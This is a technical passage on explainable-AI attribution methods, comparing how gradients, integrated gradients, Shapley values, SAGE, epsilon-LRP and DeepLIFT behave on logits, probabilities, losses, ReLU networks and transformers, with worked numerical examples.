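In a non-linear model, a feature can have a large contribution and almost no sensitivity. Sarpong and Commey use the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1, with the baseline at zero. The output has risen by 0.993 from the baseline, but the gradient is only 0.034, and so is gradient times input. The gradient is correct as a sensitivity, because increasing x further would barely change the output, though Sarpong and Commey treat both results as failures. Gradient times input is wrong as a contribution, because it assumes that the slope at x holds all the way back to the baseline. Integrated gradients averages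 the slope over that range and gives 0.993.

### Logit or probability

A classifier with two classes usually computes a score z, called the logit, and converts it to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The logit is also the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Take the logit

z = −4 + 6·x₁ + 3·x₂

at the input (1, 1), with the baseline at zero.

| Features present | Logit | Probability |
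|---|---|---|
| None | −4 | 0.018 |
| x₁ only | 2 | 0.881 |
| x₂ only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both | 5 | 0.993 |

Adding x₂ always raises the logit by 3. But it raises the probability by 0.251 if x₁ is absent and by only 0.113 if x₁ is present, because the probability is then already close to 1. The sigmoid therefore creates an interaction between x₁ and x₂ that the logit does not have.

| Method | Attribution of the logit | Attribution of the probability |
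|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (6, 3) | (0.040, 0.020) |
| Occlusion-1 | (6, 3) | (0.72, 0.11) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, 3) | (0.65, 0.33) |
| Baseline Shapley value | (6, 3) | (0.79, 0.18) |

All four methods agree on the logit, but no two agree on the probability. Integrated gradients keeps the ratio of 2 to 1 because the sigmoid multiplies both derivatives by the same factor, p(1 − p), at every point on the path. The Shapley ratio grows to more than 4 to 1. So whether two methods agree about a model can depend on which of its outputs they explain.

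*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), which introduced DeepLIFT, recommends explaining the logit rather than the probability. In its example, the logit is x₁ + x₂ and the baseline is zero. At (50, 0), the attributions of the probability to x₁ and x₂ are 0.5 and 0. At (100, 100), they are 0.25 each, even though x₁ adds twice as much to the logit as it did at (50, 0).

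*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) makes a similar case with a medical triage note that contains two redundant warning signs. Removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. The paper treats the small drop in probability as misleading and applies KernelSHAP to the log-odds instead. But the drop of 0.046 is the relevant number for someone who acts on the probability. The same change makes the other answer about five times as likely, which matters more to someone worried about rare errors.

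### How much the choice of output changes attributions

If the logit is linear and absent features are set to one fixed baseline, explaining the probability instead of the logit cannot reverse the sign of a feature's Shapley value, because the sigmoid is an increasing function. The sign can reverse if the values of absent features are drawn from a distribution.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, analyse the log-odds β₀ + x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Suppose β₀ = 1, the standard deviations are 2 and 1, and an applicant is average on both features. The applicant's log-odds equal the mean, so both features get zero attribution. But the applicant's probability is 0.73, while the average probability is about 0.64, because the sigmoid flattens near the top and low log-odds pull the average down more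 than high log-odds raise it. Their formulas attribute about 0.07 of the difference to x₁ and 0.02 to x₂. A value slightly below average then has a negative attribution for the log-odds and a positive one for the probability.

Kumar and Chandran also explain a third output, the decision to accept or reject at a log-odds cutoff of zero. They simulated a million inputs for each of several settings. The table gives the share of inputs on which the attributions differed in the setting just described.

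| Outputs compared | Different sign | Different top feature |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds and probability | 10.7% | 5.5% |
| Probability and decision | 16.8% | 5.2% |
| Log-odds and decision | 23.9% | 10.8% |

Attributions for the log-odds and the probability almost always had the same signs when the log-odds varied very little, because the sigmoid is nearly straight over a short range. When the log-odds varied enormously, attributions for the probability and the decision almost always had the same signs, because the sigmoid then resembles a step.

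These percentages describe an artificial model with two features, so they don't measure how often the problem arises in practice. They show that changing which output is explained can change the top feature, even when the model, the data and the Shapley formula stay the same. Kumar and Chandran advise explaining the output that people use, such as the decision for a rejected applicant and the probability for an estimate of default rates. Attributions of a decision jump at the cutoff, however, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations.

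There is less evidence from trained models. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows a tree model whose important features rank differently for the log-odds and the probability, although it obtained the probability attributions by rescaling the log-odds ones. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared the two outputs for several families of image attribution methods on three datasets and found largely consistent benchmark scores, but different attributions can receive similar scores.

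### Which class, and compared with what

With more than two classes, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by dividing each e^(zᵢ) by the sum of these exponentials over all classes. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) points out that two networks can therefore give identical probabilities near an input but have very different logit gradients. If we regard the probabilities as the function a network computes, attributions of a single logit lack implementation invariance.

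The probability gradient avoids this because it compares the classes:

∂p_c/∂x = p_c · (∂z_c/∂x − average of ∂zᵢ/∂x over all classes, weighted by their probabilities)

For example, suppose an image classifier has the logits

cat = 3·fur + 2·ears, dog = 3·fur, car = 0

and the image has both fur and pointed ears, so both features equal 1.

| Quantity explained | Fur | Ears |
|---|---|---|
| Cat logit | 3 | 2 |
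| Cat logit minus car logit | 3 | 2 |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | 0 | 2 |
| Cat logit minus the mean of all three | 1 | 1.33 |
| Cat probability (gradient) | 0.02 | 0.22 |

Fur is the main reason the cat logit is high, but it doesn't help to tell a cat from a dog. The probability gradient is close to zero for fur because dog is the only serious competitor here. As a correction for logits, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* proposes subtracting the mean over classes, which also removes any amount common to all classes.

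Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, except for methods such as Grad-CAM, whose gradients tend to vanish when the probability is close to 1. They also tried the logarithm of the probability in preliminary tests with Grad-CAM and a related method, but with few exceptions the results looked much like those for the probability.

For the gradient, integrated gradients and Shapley values, attributing the difference between two logits gives the same result as subtracting their separate attributions, provided the baseline is the same. *A Mathematical Theory of Ranking* (2026) recommends explaining the difference directly when comparing the scores of two ranked items, because separate explanations can depend on irrelevant choices of baseline and scaling.

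The DeepLIFT paper used such contrasts to test methods on handwritten digits. To turn an 8 into a 3 or a 6, the researchers subtracted each pixel's score for the target digit from its score for 8 and erased up to 157 pixels with the largest positive differences. They measured how far this moved the log-odds towards the target. A version of DeepLIFT that handles positive and negative contributions separately did best. Guided backpropagation did poorly, perhaps because it discards negative gradients. Explaining a single class score is a different task, and a method that does well on this test could still be poor at it.

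### Prediction or loss

SHAP explains a prediction without reference to the correct answer. *Explaining by Removing* contrasts it with LossSHAP, which applies the Shapley value to the model's error:

v(S) = −loss(output with only S present, correct label)

Because of the minus sign, a feature gets a positive score when it makes the prediction more accurate. In the earlier example, the logit is −4 + 6·x₁ + 3·x₂ and the input is (1, 1). If the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, the loss-based attribution is (2.60, 1.41) for label 1 and (−3.40, −1.59) for label 0. The scores for label 0 are negative because both features move the prediction towards the wrong class. The SHAP values are the same for both labels.

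SAGE (Shapley Additive Global importancE) extends this to a whole dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) defines a feature's SAGE value as its Shapley value for the reduction in average loss, and shows that this equals the feature's average LossSHAP value over all inputs.

A feature can strongly influence predictions and still make them worse. Suppose the outcome is y = x₁, but the model has learned f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The SHAP values are x₁ and x₂, so the features influence the predictions equally. The table compares three scores for the dataset, two of which are based on squared-error loss.

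| Score | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Shapley Effects (error relative to the model's own full output) | 1 | 1 |
| SAGE (error relative to the true outcome) | 1 | −1 |

Shapley Effects, another method in the removal framework, measures how well a subset of features reproduces the model's own output, so it needs no labels. Only SAGE detects that x₂ is harmful. Covert and colleagues show that for squared error or cross-entropy loss, no SAGE value is negative if the model is optimal, so a clearly negative value suggests a flawed model. They also report that SAGE can help find corrupted features when a model performs unexpectedly badly.

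SAGE's definition uses conditional removal, so it too can assign importance to features the model never uses, as *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) notes. In practice, Covert and colleagues' sampling algorithm uses marginal removal.

### Signed and absolute scores

Taking absolute values loses information only if some features count against the prediction. Ancona and colleagues showed experimentally that some do, since erasing pixels with negative attributions from a handwritten digit increased the score of the target class. Deep Taylor Decomposition would miss this because it assumes there is no negative evidence and produces only positive attributions.

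However, signs can be unreliable in large networks, and taking absolute values only hides the errors. Ancona and colleagues found that the gradient-based methods were poor at predicting the sign of a feature's effect on the output of Inception V3, an image classifier.

Taking absolute values before averaging attributions over a dataset can give a different result from taking them afterwards. In the SAGE example, each feature's signed SHAP values average to zero because positive and negative values cancel, while the absolute values average to 0.80. A feature can therefore strongly affect every prediction and still have a signed average near zero.

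### Comparisons that need a common quantity

Several common comparisons are ill-posed until the methods explain the same thing:

- The gradient against SHAP, because one is a sensitivity and the other a contribution. Multiplying the gradient by the distance from the baseline gives both the same units.
- One method applied to logits and another to probabilities.
- An attribution of one class score against an attribution of the difference between two classes.
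- SHAP against SAGE or a permutation test, because the last two measure accuracy.
- Absolute gradients against signed attributions, if the comparison uses signs or ranks features from most positive to most negative.

Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units, such as pixels or segments. They then compare value functions and baselines and estimate the numerical error, and call the methods substantively different only if all of these match. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) follows the first rule by having every method explain the log-odds of a linear classifier or the logit of a neural network. It warns against comparing magnitudes between the two models.

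Matching the quantity does not remove every disagreement, such as the one between integrated gradients and the baseline Shapley value for x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂.

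## Relevance propagation and DeepLIFT as modified gradients

Local function approximation does not cover epsilon-LRP and DeepLIFT, but Ancona and colleagues found a simple description of both. Each method calculates the gradient as usual, except that it replaces the derivative of every activation function with a different slope, and then multiplies the result by the input. We can use this description to work out which networks make the two methods match gradient times input or integrated gradients.

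### The two backward rules

A unit j in a neural network takes a weighted sum of the units below it and applies an activation function h, such as ReLU:

z_j = Σᵢ w_ji · aᵢ + b_j, and a_j = h(z_j)

Here aᵢ is the output of unit i (or the value of a feature, in the lowest layer), w_ji is a weight, and b_j is a constant called the bias.

Epsilon-LRP starts with the model's output, which it calls the relevance of the output unit. Each unit j then hands its relevance r_j down to the units below in proportion to what they added to z_j:

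rᵢ = Σ_j [w_ji · aᵢ / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j))] · r_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. In this version, z_j includes the bias, so some of the relevance goes to the bias instead of the features.

DeepLIFT comes in several versions, and the one here uses its "Rescale" rule. It first runs the network on the baseline and records the values z′_j and a′_j at every unit. It then starts from f(x) − f(x′) and divides up changes instead of values:

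rᵢ = Σ_j [w_ji · (aᵢ − a′ᵢ) / (z_j − z′_j)] · r_j

The bias is the same in both runs, so it cancels out of z_j − z′_j.

### Why both are gradients with altered slopes

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a gradient, also works down from the output. If m_j is the derivative of the output with respect to a_j, the chain rule gives

mᵢ = Σ_j w_ji · (slope of h at z_j) · m_j

To compare epsilon-LRP with this, ignore ε and suppose that every unit j in some layer has relevance a_j · m_j for some number m_j. This is true of the output unit, with m = 1. Since a_j = h(z_j), the rule for the layer below becomes

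rᵢ = Σ_j (w_ji · aᵢ / z_j) · a_j · m_j = aᵢ · Σ_j w_ji · (h(z_j) / z_j) · m_j

The relevance in the lower layer therefore has the same form, aᵢ · mᵢ, where mᵢ follows the chain rule with h(z_j)/z_j in place of the slope. Repeating this step down to the input gives φᵢ = xᵢ · mᵢ, which is Proposition 1.

Proposition 2 is the same claim for DeepLIFT. If the relevance of unit j is (a_j − a′_j) · m_j, the same substitution replaces the slope with (h(z_j) − h(z′_j)) / (z_j − z′_j).

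| Method | Multiplies by | Slope at each activation function |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | xᵢ | Slope of h at z |
| Epsilon-LRP | xᵢ | h(z) / z |
| DeepLIFT | xᵢ − x′ᵢ | (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′) |

On a graph of h, the first is the slope of the tangent at z, the second is the slope of the line from the origin to the point at z, and the third is the slope of the line between the points at z′ and z.

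Integrated gradients and Occlusion-1 also multiply the input by an average slope, but they average over whole inputs rather than at each activation function. Ancona and colleagues point out that Occlusion-1 equals xᵢ times the average of ∂f/∂xᵢ as xᵢ alone moves from zero to its actual value.

### ReLU networks, with and without biases

The slope of ReLU and the ratio h(z)/z are both 1 if z is positive and 0 if z is negative. Epsilon-LRP therefore equals gradient times input in any network whose only activation function is ReLU. This is the first half of Proposition 3, and Ancona and colleagues credit Shrikumar and colleagues and Kindermans and colleagues with earlier proofs, both from 2016. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without biases, but this restriction is unnecessary when the propagation rule assigns the bias its share of relevance.

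The second half concerns networks that have no biases and whose activation functions satisfy h(0) = 0, as both ReLU and tanh do. An input of all zeros then produces zero at every unit, so DeepLIFT's slope with a zero baseline reduces to h(z)/z, and DeepLIFT equals epsilon-LRP. In a tanh network, neither method equals gradient times input, because h(z)/z differs from the slope of tanh. At z = 2, for example, h(z)/z is 0.48 and the slope is 0.07.

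If the network is bias-free and uses only ReLU, integrated gradients with a zero baseline gives the same attributions as the other three methods. Multiplying the input by a positive number α multiplies every z in the network by α, so no unit switches on or off between zero and x. The gradient is therefore constant along the line from zero to x, and its average equals the gradient at x.

The table gives the attributions of two small functions at the input (2, 1), with the baseline at zero. The outputs are 1 and 2.

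| Method | ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| Epsilon-LRP | (2, −1) | (2, 1) |
| DeepLIFT | (2, −1) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Integrated gradients | (2, −1) | (4/3, 2/3) |
| Baseline Shapley value | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) |
| Occlusion-1 | (1, −1) | (2, 1) |

The first function has no bias, so the first four methods agree. All four depend only on the gradient along the line from zero to x, so their agreement does not independently confirm the answer. The Shapley value and Occlusion-1 also use the outputs at (2, 0) and (0, 1), which are 2 and 0. The unit is off at (0, 1), but this does not affect the other methods.

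The bias of −1 in the second function causes the four methods to disagree. Along the line from the baseline to x, z rises from −1 to 2, so the unit is off for the first third. Integrated gradients averages the slope over this line and gets 2/3. DeepLIFT gets the same number from (2 − 0)/(2 − (−1)). Gradient times input uses the slope at x, which is 1, so its attributions add up to 3. Epsilon-LRP's feature attributions also add up to 3, but it assigns −1 to the bias, for a total of 2.

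*Robust Explainability*, a tutorial on gradient methods by Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), states without conditions that DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule is equivalent to gradient times input. The second column and any tanh network are counterexamples.

A bias can also make epsilon-LRP assign zero relevance to a feature that affects the output. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, the paper that introduced integrated gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) consider f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero. DeepLIFT avoids this problem by using a baseline, and attributes the full 1 to x. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan say that LRP avoids it the same way, but epsilon-LRP attributes zero to x, as Proposition 3 requires, and the bias absorbs the whole output.

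### Finite epsilon and other activation functions

The derivation of Proposition 1 ignored ε. If ε is not negligible, an active ReLU unit passes down only z/(z + ε) of what it would otherwise pass. With ε = 0.01, a unit with z = 1 passes 99% and a unit with z = 0.01 passes half. These fractions multiply from layer to layer, so a large ε leaves only the strongest contributions. Nielsen and colleagues say this reduces noise and makes explanations sparser.

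The difference can affect training. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) describes training image classifiers with a penalty on LRP relevance that falls on the background. It reports that in very deep networks this training converged stably with epsilon-LRP but not with gradient times input. The classifiers use ReLU, so the two methods would be the same if ε were zero.

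Activation functions that do not pass through the origin cause a worse problem. The sigmoid is ½ at zero, so at z = 0.01 the ratio h(z)/z is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25. A few units with small z can then dominate the explanation. Ancona and colleagues found that epsilon-LRP failed to give meaningful attributions for networks with sigmoid or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and suggested this as the reason. DeepLIFT avoids this problem because its ratio of differences can't exceed the steepest slope of h.

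### When DeepLIFT equals integrated gradients

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients give identical attributions if the network has a single layer of activation functions followed by a weighted sum. As the network's input moves along the line from x′ to x, the input to each activation function h moves at a constant rate from z′ to z. Integrated gradients therefore uses the average slope of h over that range, which is (h(z) − h(z′)) / (z − z′), the same slope DeepLIFT uses.

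With two or more such layers, integrated gradients averages the product of the slopes along the line, while DeepLIFT multiplies their separate averages, which generally gives a different result. Sarpong and Commey note that DeepLIFT converges to integrated gradients when the input is very close to the baseline. For a smooth model this is weak agreement, because the gradient multiplied by x − x′ also converges to the same values.

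*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) says that DeepLIFT on a ReLU network is a fixed linear function of x − x′ as long as changes in the input don't switch any unit on or off. This holds if the same units are on at the baseline as at the input. In ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the unit is off at the baseline x′ = 0. When the input turns it on, DeepLIFT's slope is z/(z + 1), where z = x₁ + x₂ − 1, so the slope changes with the input even while the unit stays on.

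### Two networks, one function

Consider the networks

A: ReLU(x₁ − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

B: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

If x₁ is at least 1, the extra ReLU in B has no effect. If x₁ is below 1, both networks output zero. They therefore compute the same function, and a method with implementation invariance must give them the same attributions. The example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues, whose version of A also applies ReLU to x₁. At (3, 1), with a zero baseline and an output of 1, the attributions are:

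| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Epsilon-LRP, bias takes a share | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| Epsilon-LRP, bias takes no share | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |

In network A, the outer unit's z goes from −1 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of ½ for that unit. The attributions are 3 · ½ = 3/2 for x₁ and −1 · ½ = −½ for x₂. In network B, the outer unit's z goes from 0 to 1, so its slope is 1, and the unit for x₁ − 1 has a slope of 2/3. The attributions are 3 · 2/3 = 2 for x₁ and −1 for x₂.

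Network B also shows how DeepLIFT can differ from integrated gradients. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the outer z falls from 0 to −1/3 and then rises to 1, so the outer unit is on for only half of the path. DeepLIFT compares the two endpoints, so it treats the unit as on throughout.

Sundararajan and colleagues explain the failure by noting that ratios of differences do not obey the chain rule in general. Derivatives do obey it, so the gradient does not depend on the intermediate steps of a calculation. The inequality they print to illustrate this is actually an equality, because the intermediate difference cancels. The chain rule fails for ratios of differences only when several units feed into one, as in network B.

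They also say that LRP gives the two networks different attributions. This is correct if the bias takes no share of relevance. If it does take a share, epsilon-LRP equals gradient times input in both networks, and the gradient depends only on the function a network computes. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) also lists LRP among the methods that lack implementation invariance. This is right for LRP in general, but not for the version in Proposition 3 on ReLU networks when ε is negligible.

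Other LRP rules can fail badly. The z⁺ rule passes relevance only to units that contributed positively. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds a layer to VGG19, an image classifier, in which new contributions from irrelevant regions of the input cancel exactly, so the classifier's outputs stay the same. The z⁺ rule drops the negative half of each cancelling pair, so nearly all the attribution moves to the irrelevant regions.

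Sundararajan and colleagues object to such dependence because chance factors in training, such as the starting weights, can determine which of two equivalent networks results. Someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its answer may find the objection less compelling, but then can't treat DeepLIFT's (2, −1) as a fact about the function the network computes.

### Multiplication inside the network

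Propositions 1 and 2 cover networks built from weighted sums and activation functions. Some networks also multiply units together, such as LSTMs, which are recurrent networks whose gates scale other signals up or down. Ancona and colleagues use the function ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) to show that their formulation of DeepLIFT loses completeness when units are multiplied.

At (3, 2) the output is 2 · 2 = 4, and at the zero baseline it is 0. Their formulation keeps the ordinary derivative at the product, so each factor's slope is the value of the other factor, which is 2. DeepLIFT therefore attributes 3 · (2/3) · 2 = 4 to x₁ and 2 · 1 · 2 = 4 to x₂. These add up to 8, twice the change in output. Integrated gradients gives (8/3, 4/3), which adds up to 4.

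### Sensitivity-n

Ancona and colleagues define a property called Sensitivity-n to compare the methods on trained networks. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, their attributions add up to the change in output when all n are set to zero. Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. When n is the total number of features, Sensitivity-n is completeness with a zero baseline.

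Their Proposition 4 says that gradient times input, integrated gradients, epsilon-LRP, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1 all satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. For example, with ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (2, 1), setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1, setting x₂ to zero raises it by 1, and setting both to zero lowers it by 1. The attributions would have to be 1 and −1 but sum to 1, which is impossible. The proof assumes that every non-linear model contains such a pair of features. But x₁² + x₂² contains none, and Occlusion-1 satisfies Sensitivity-n for every n on that model. Failing the test is therefore a sign of interactions between features rather than of non-linearity alone.

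No method passes in general, so the team measured how close each one came. For each input and each n, they drew 100 random sets of n features and computed the correlation between the summed attributions and the actual change in output. They averaged the correlations over about a thousand inputs per dataset, varying n from 1 to about 80% of the features.

| Data | Networks | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
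| MNIST digits | Fully connected and convolutional, each with ReLU, tanh, sigmoid and softplus | 97.9% to 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 images | Convolutional, ReLU | 80.5% |
| ImageNet-type images | Inception V3 | 95.9% |
| IMDB film reviews | Shallow fully connected network, and an LSTM | 87.3% for both |

The results mostly follow the theory. Epsilon-LRP matched gradient times input on ReLU networks but failed with sigmoid and softplus activations. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were very close except on the LSTM. The team therefore recommends DeepLIFT as a faster approximation only for networks without multiplication. On the shallow IMDB network, all the methods coincided, with near-maximal correlation at almost every n, which suggests this network had learned a nearly linear function.

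Occlusion-1 did best for very small sets of features, but its correlation fell steadily as n grew in every experiment. The other methods better predicted the effect of removing many features together. The same pattern appeared in a test that removed pixels from an image of a zero in order of attribution. Removing the pixels that Occlusion-1 ranked highest changed the output faster at first, but after about 20 pixels, removing those that integrated gradients ranked highest had the larger effect.

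Correlation ignores scale, so a method can do well on this test even if its attributions add up to the wrong total. The test also treats a feature as absent when it equals zero. Pixel values in these experiments range from −1 to 1, so "removing" a pixel turns it mid-grey. Changing a black background pixel to grey therefore counts as removing information.

### Transformers

The equivalences fail in two places in transformers, the networks behind current language models. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) identify both places in *XAI for Transformers* by writing gradient times input as an LRP rule and checking whether each part of the network passes on as much relevance as it receives.

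Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling all the activations leaves the result almost unchanged, so gradient times input assigns them a total of nearly zero. Attention forms a weighted average of the vectors for different words. The weights also depend on the words, which adds a term to the gradient-times-input total that can raise or lower it.

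To fix this, they treat the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants and then compute gradient times input. For example, the simplified normalisation x₁/√(x₁² + x₂²) outputs 0.6 at (3, 4). Ordinary gradient times input gives (0.384, −0.384), which sums to zero, while holding the square root constant gives (0.6, 0). The result is still a modified gradient, but it is no longer gradient times input for the original model.

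Many transformers also use a different activation function, GELU, h(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists an LRP rule that treats Φ(z) as a constant. The resulting slope is Φ(z) = h(z)/z, the same as in Proposition 1. At z = −1 this slope is 0.16, while the true slope of GELU is −0.08, so epsilon-LRP and gradient times input can give attributions of opposite sign.

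*RelP* also shows how much ordinary gradients and LRP can differ in practice. It scores internal components of language models and compares the scores with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on a different prompt and measures the change in output. The test used 100 pairs of prompts in which the model has to identify the indirect object of a sentence. For one type of component in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for ordinary gradients and 0.956 for the LRP version. The gap was smaller for some other components.

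AttnLRP, a variant from 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. Where two quantities multiply, it gives each half of the relevance, whereas gradient times input would give each the whole. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) show in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that AttnLRP can still be computed as a modified gradient times input. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) runs LRP on forecasting models in a similar way. So the idea behind Proposition 1 also applies to transformers, even though the equality in Proposition 3 does not.

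Arras and colleagues point out that the relevance of the input words adds up to the model's output only if every bias term is zero. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026), which applies AttnLRP to models that process both images and text, omits the bias term because it carries no information specific to the input.

The halving rule also breaks implementation invariance. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows this with the product x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network computes (x₁x₂)x₃, the attribution is (6, 6, 12). If it computes x₁(x₂x₃), the attribution is (12, 6, 6). The paper also compares two versions of a small attention network for handwritten digits that have the same weights and differ only in the order of multiplication. The correlation between their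 attributions was 0.79 for AttnLRP and 1.0 for integrated gradients. These networks left out the softmax that standard attention applies between the two multiplications. With softmax in place the order can't be switched, so the experiment does not measure how large the problem is in ordinary transformers.

You et al. also compared the LRP variants with Occlusion-1, which masks one word at a time, on BERT, a standard language model. On short film reviews, the variant with constant attention weights had a correlation of 0.52 with Occlusion-1, against 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the correlations were 0.26 and 0.25. A second test, which removes words in order of relevance, slightly favoured AttnLRP on the short reviews and the constant-weight variant on the long ones. Neither variant is therefore a reliable substitute for Occlusion-1, and which one does better depends on the test and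 the data.

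## How each method divides the effects of interacting features

For the running example, f(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + 6·x₁²·x₂ at (1, 2), integrated gradients gives (8, 6) and the baseline Shapley value gives (6, 8), because they divide the joint effect of x₁ and x₂ differently. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) builds a framework on such differences. It expresses fourteen methods as weighted sums of a model's separate effects, so each method amounts to a list of weights.

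### Independent effects and interactions

Their introductory example is a model that scores how much a scene looks like a study room:

f = 3·book + 2·desk·lamp·book

Each variable is 1 if the object is present and 0 if it is absent. The book's independent effect is 3, because it adds 3 whatever else is in the room. The other 2 is an interaction, because it appears only if all three objects are present.

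A trained network has no such formula to read off, so we need a definition that uses only the model's outputs. The economist John Harsanyi supplied one for cooperative games in 1963. With v(S) as the output when the features in S keep their values and the others are at the baseline, the Harsanyi dividend of a set S is

H(S) = v(S) − v(∅) − the sum of H(T) over all smaller non-empty subsets T of S

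For a single feature this is v({i}) − v(∅), its independent effect. For two features it works out as

H({1, 2}) = v({1, 2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The running example has outputs 0, 0, 2 and 14. The independent effects are therefore 0 for x₁ and 2 for x₂, and the interaction is 14 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 12.

These numbers depend on the baseline as well as the model. If the baseline moves to (0, 1), the outputs become 1, 7, 2 and 14, so the independent effects are 6 and 1, and the interaction is 6. Half of the earlier joint effect is now attributed to x₁ alone, because x₂ is already 1 in the new baseline.

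### Taylor terms and the proof that they add up to the dividend

The dividend gives the size of an interaction, but integrated gradients also depends on its form. Deng and colleagues therefore expand the model as a Taylor series around the baseline, which writes f(x) − f(x′) as a sum of terms

I(κ) = c(κ) · (x₁ − x′₁)^κ₁ · … · (x_d − x′_d)^κ_d

Here κᵢ is the degree of feature i in the term. The coefficient c(κ) is the partial derivative of f at the baseline, taken κᵢ times in each xᵢ, divided by κ₁!·…·κ_d!. A term is a Taylor interaction if at least two features have positive degree. The running example is a polynomial, so it is its own Taylor series. Its term x₂ has degrees (0, 1) and value 2, and its term 6·x₁²·x₂ has degrees (2, 1) and value 12.

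Theorem 1 of the paper says that the Taylor terms that involve exactly the features in S add up to the dividend H(S). The proof has three steps:

1. Set every feature outside some set T to its baseline value. Any term that involves one of those features now contains a factor of zero, so it vanishes. The other terms don't change.
2. The output v(T) is therefore f(x′) plus all the terms whose features lie inside T. Group these terms by the exact set of features they involve, and write J(S) for the total of each group. Then v(T) = f(x′) + the sum of J(S) over all non-empty subsets S of T.
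3. Only one collection of numbers satisfies this equation for every T. The one-feature sets fix J({1}), J({2}) and so on, the two-feature sets then fix the pairs, and larger sets follow in the same way. The Harsanyi dividends satisfy the equation by definition, so J(S) = H(S).

### Three ways to divide an interaction

Occlusion-1 sets feature i to its baseline, which removes every term that involves i. The drop in output is therefore the independent effect of i plus the full effect of every interaction that includes i. An interaction among three features is counted three times, once for each feature. In the study-room example with all objects present, Occlusion-1 gives 5 to the book and 2 each to the desk and the lamp, which adds up to 9 when the output is 5.

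The Shapley value averages each feature's contribution over all orders in which the features can be added. In each order, the interaction among a set of features S appears when the last member of S is added, and that member gets full credit for it. Each member is equally likely to be last, so on average each receives 1/|S| of the interaction's effect, where |S| is the number of features in S. Deng and colleagues derive the same weight by counting subsets.

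Integrated gradients moves all the features together, from the baseline to x. At a fraction α of the way, a term of total degree k has the value α^k · I(κ). Differentiating with respect to xᵢ and multiplying by (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) gives κᵢ · α^(k−1) · I(κ), and the integral from 0 to 1 is

(κᵢ/k) · I(κ)

Each feature receives a share proportional to its degree. For x₁²·x₂·x₃², the shares are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5, whereas the Shapley value gives each a third.

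In the running example all three methods credit x₂ with its independent effect of 2. They divide the interaction of 12 as follows.

| Method | Share for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | (6, 2 + 6) = (6, 8) |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3 | 1/3 | (8, 2 + 4) = (8, 6) |
| Occlusion-1 | 1 | 1 | (12, 2 + 12) = (12, 14) |

The reversal between (8, 6) and (6, 8) comes entirely from the square on x₁. Without the square, the degrees would be equal and the two methods would agree.

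LIME is not among the fourteen methods, but the same reasoning covers the version analysed earlier, which has no penalty and keeps each feature independently with probability w. Its coefficient for feature i is the average output with i minus the average output without it. An interaction among the features in a set S contributes only when all of them are present, so each feature i in S receives w^(|S|−1) of the interaction. If all masks have equal weight, w is ½.

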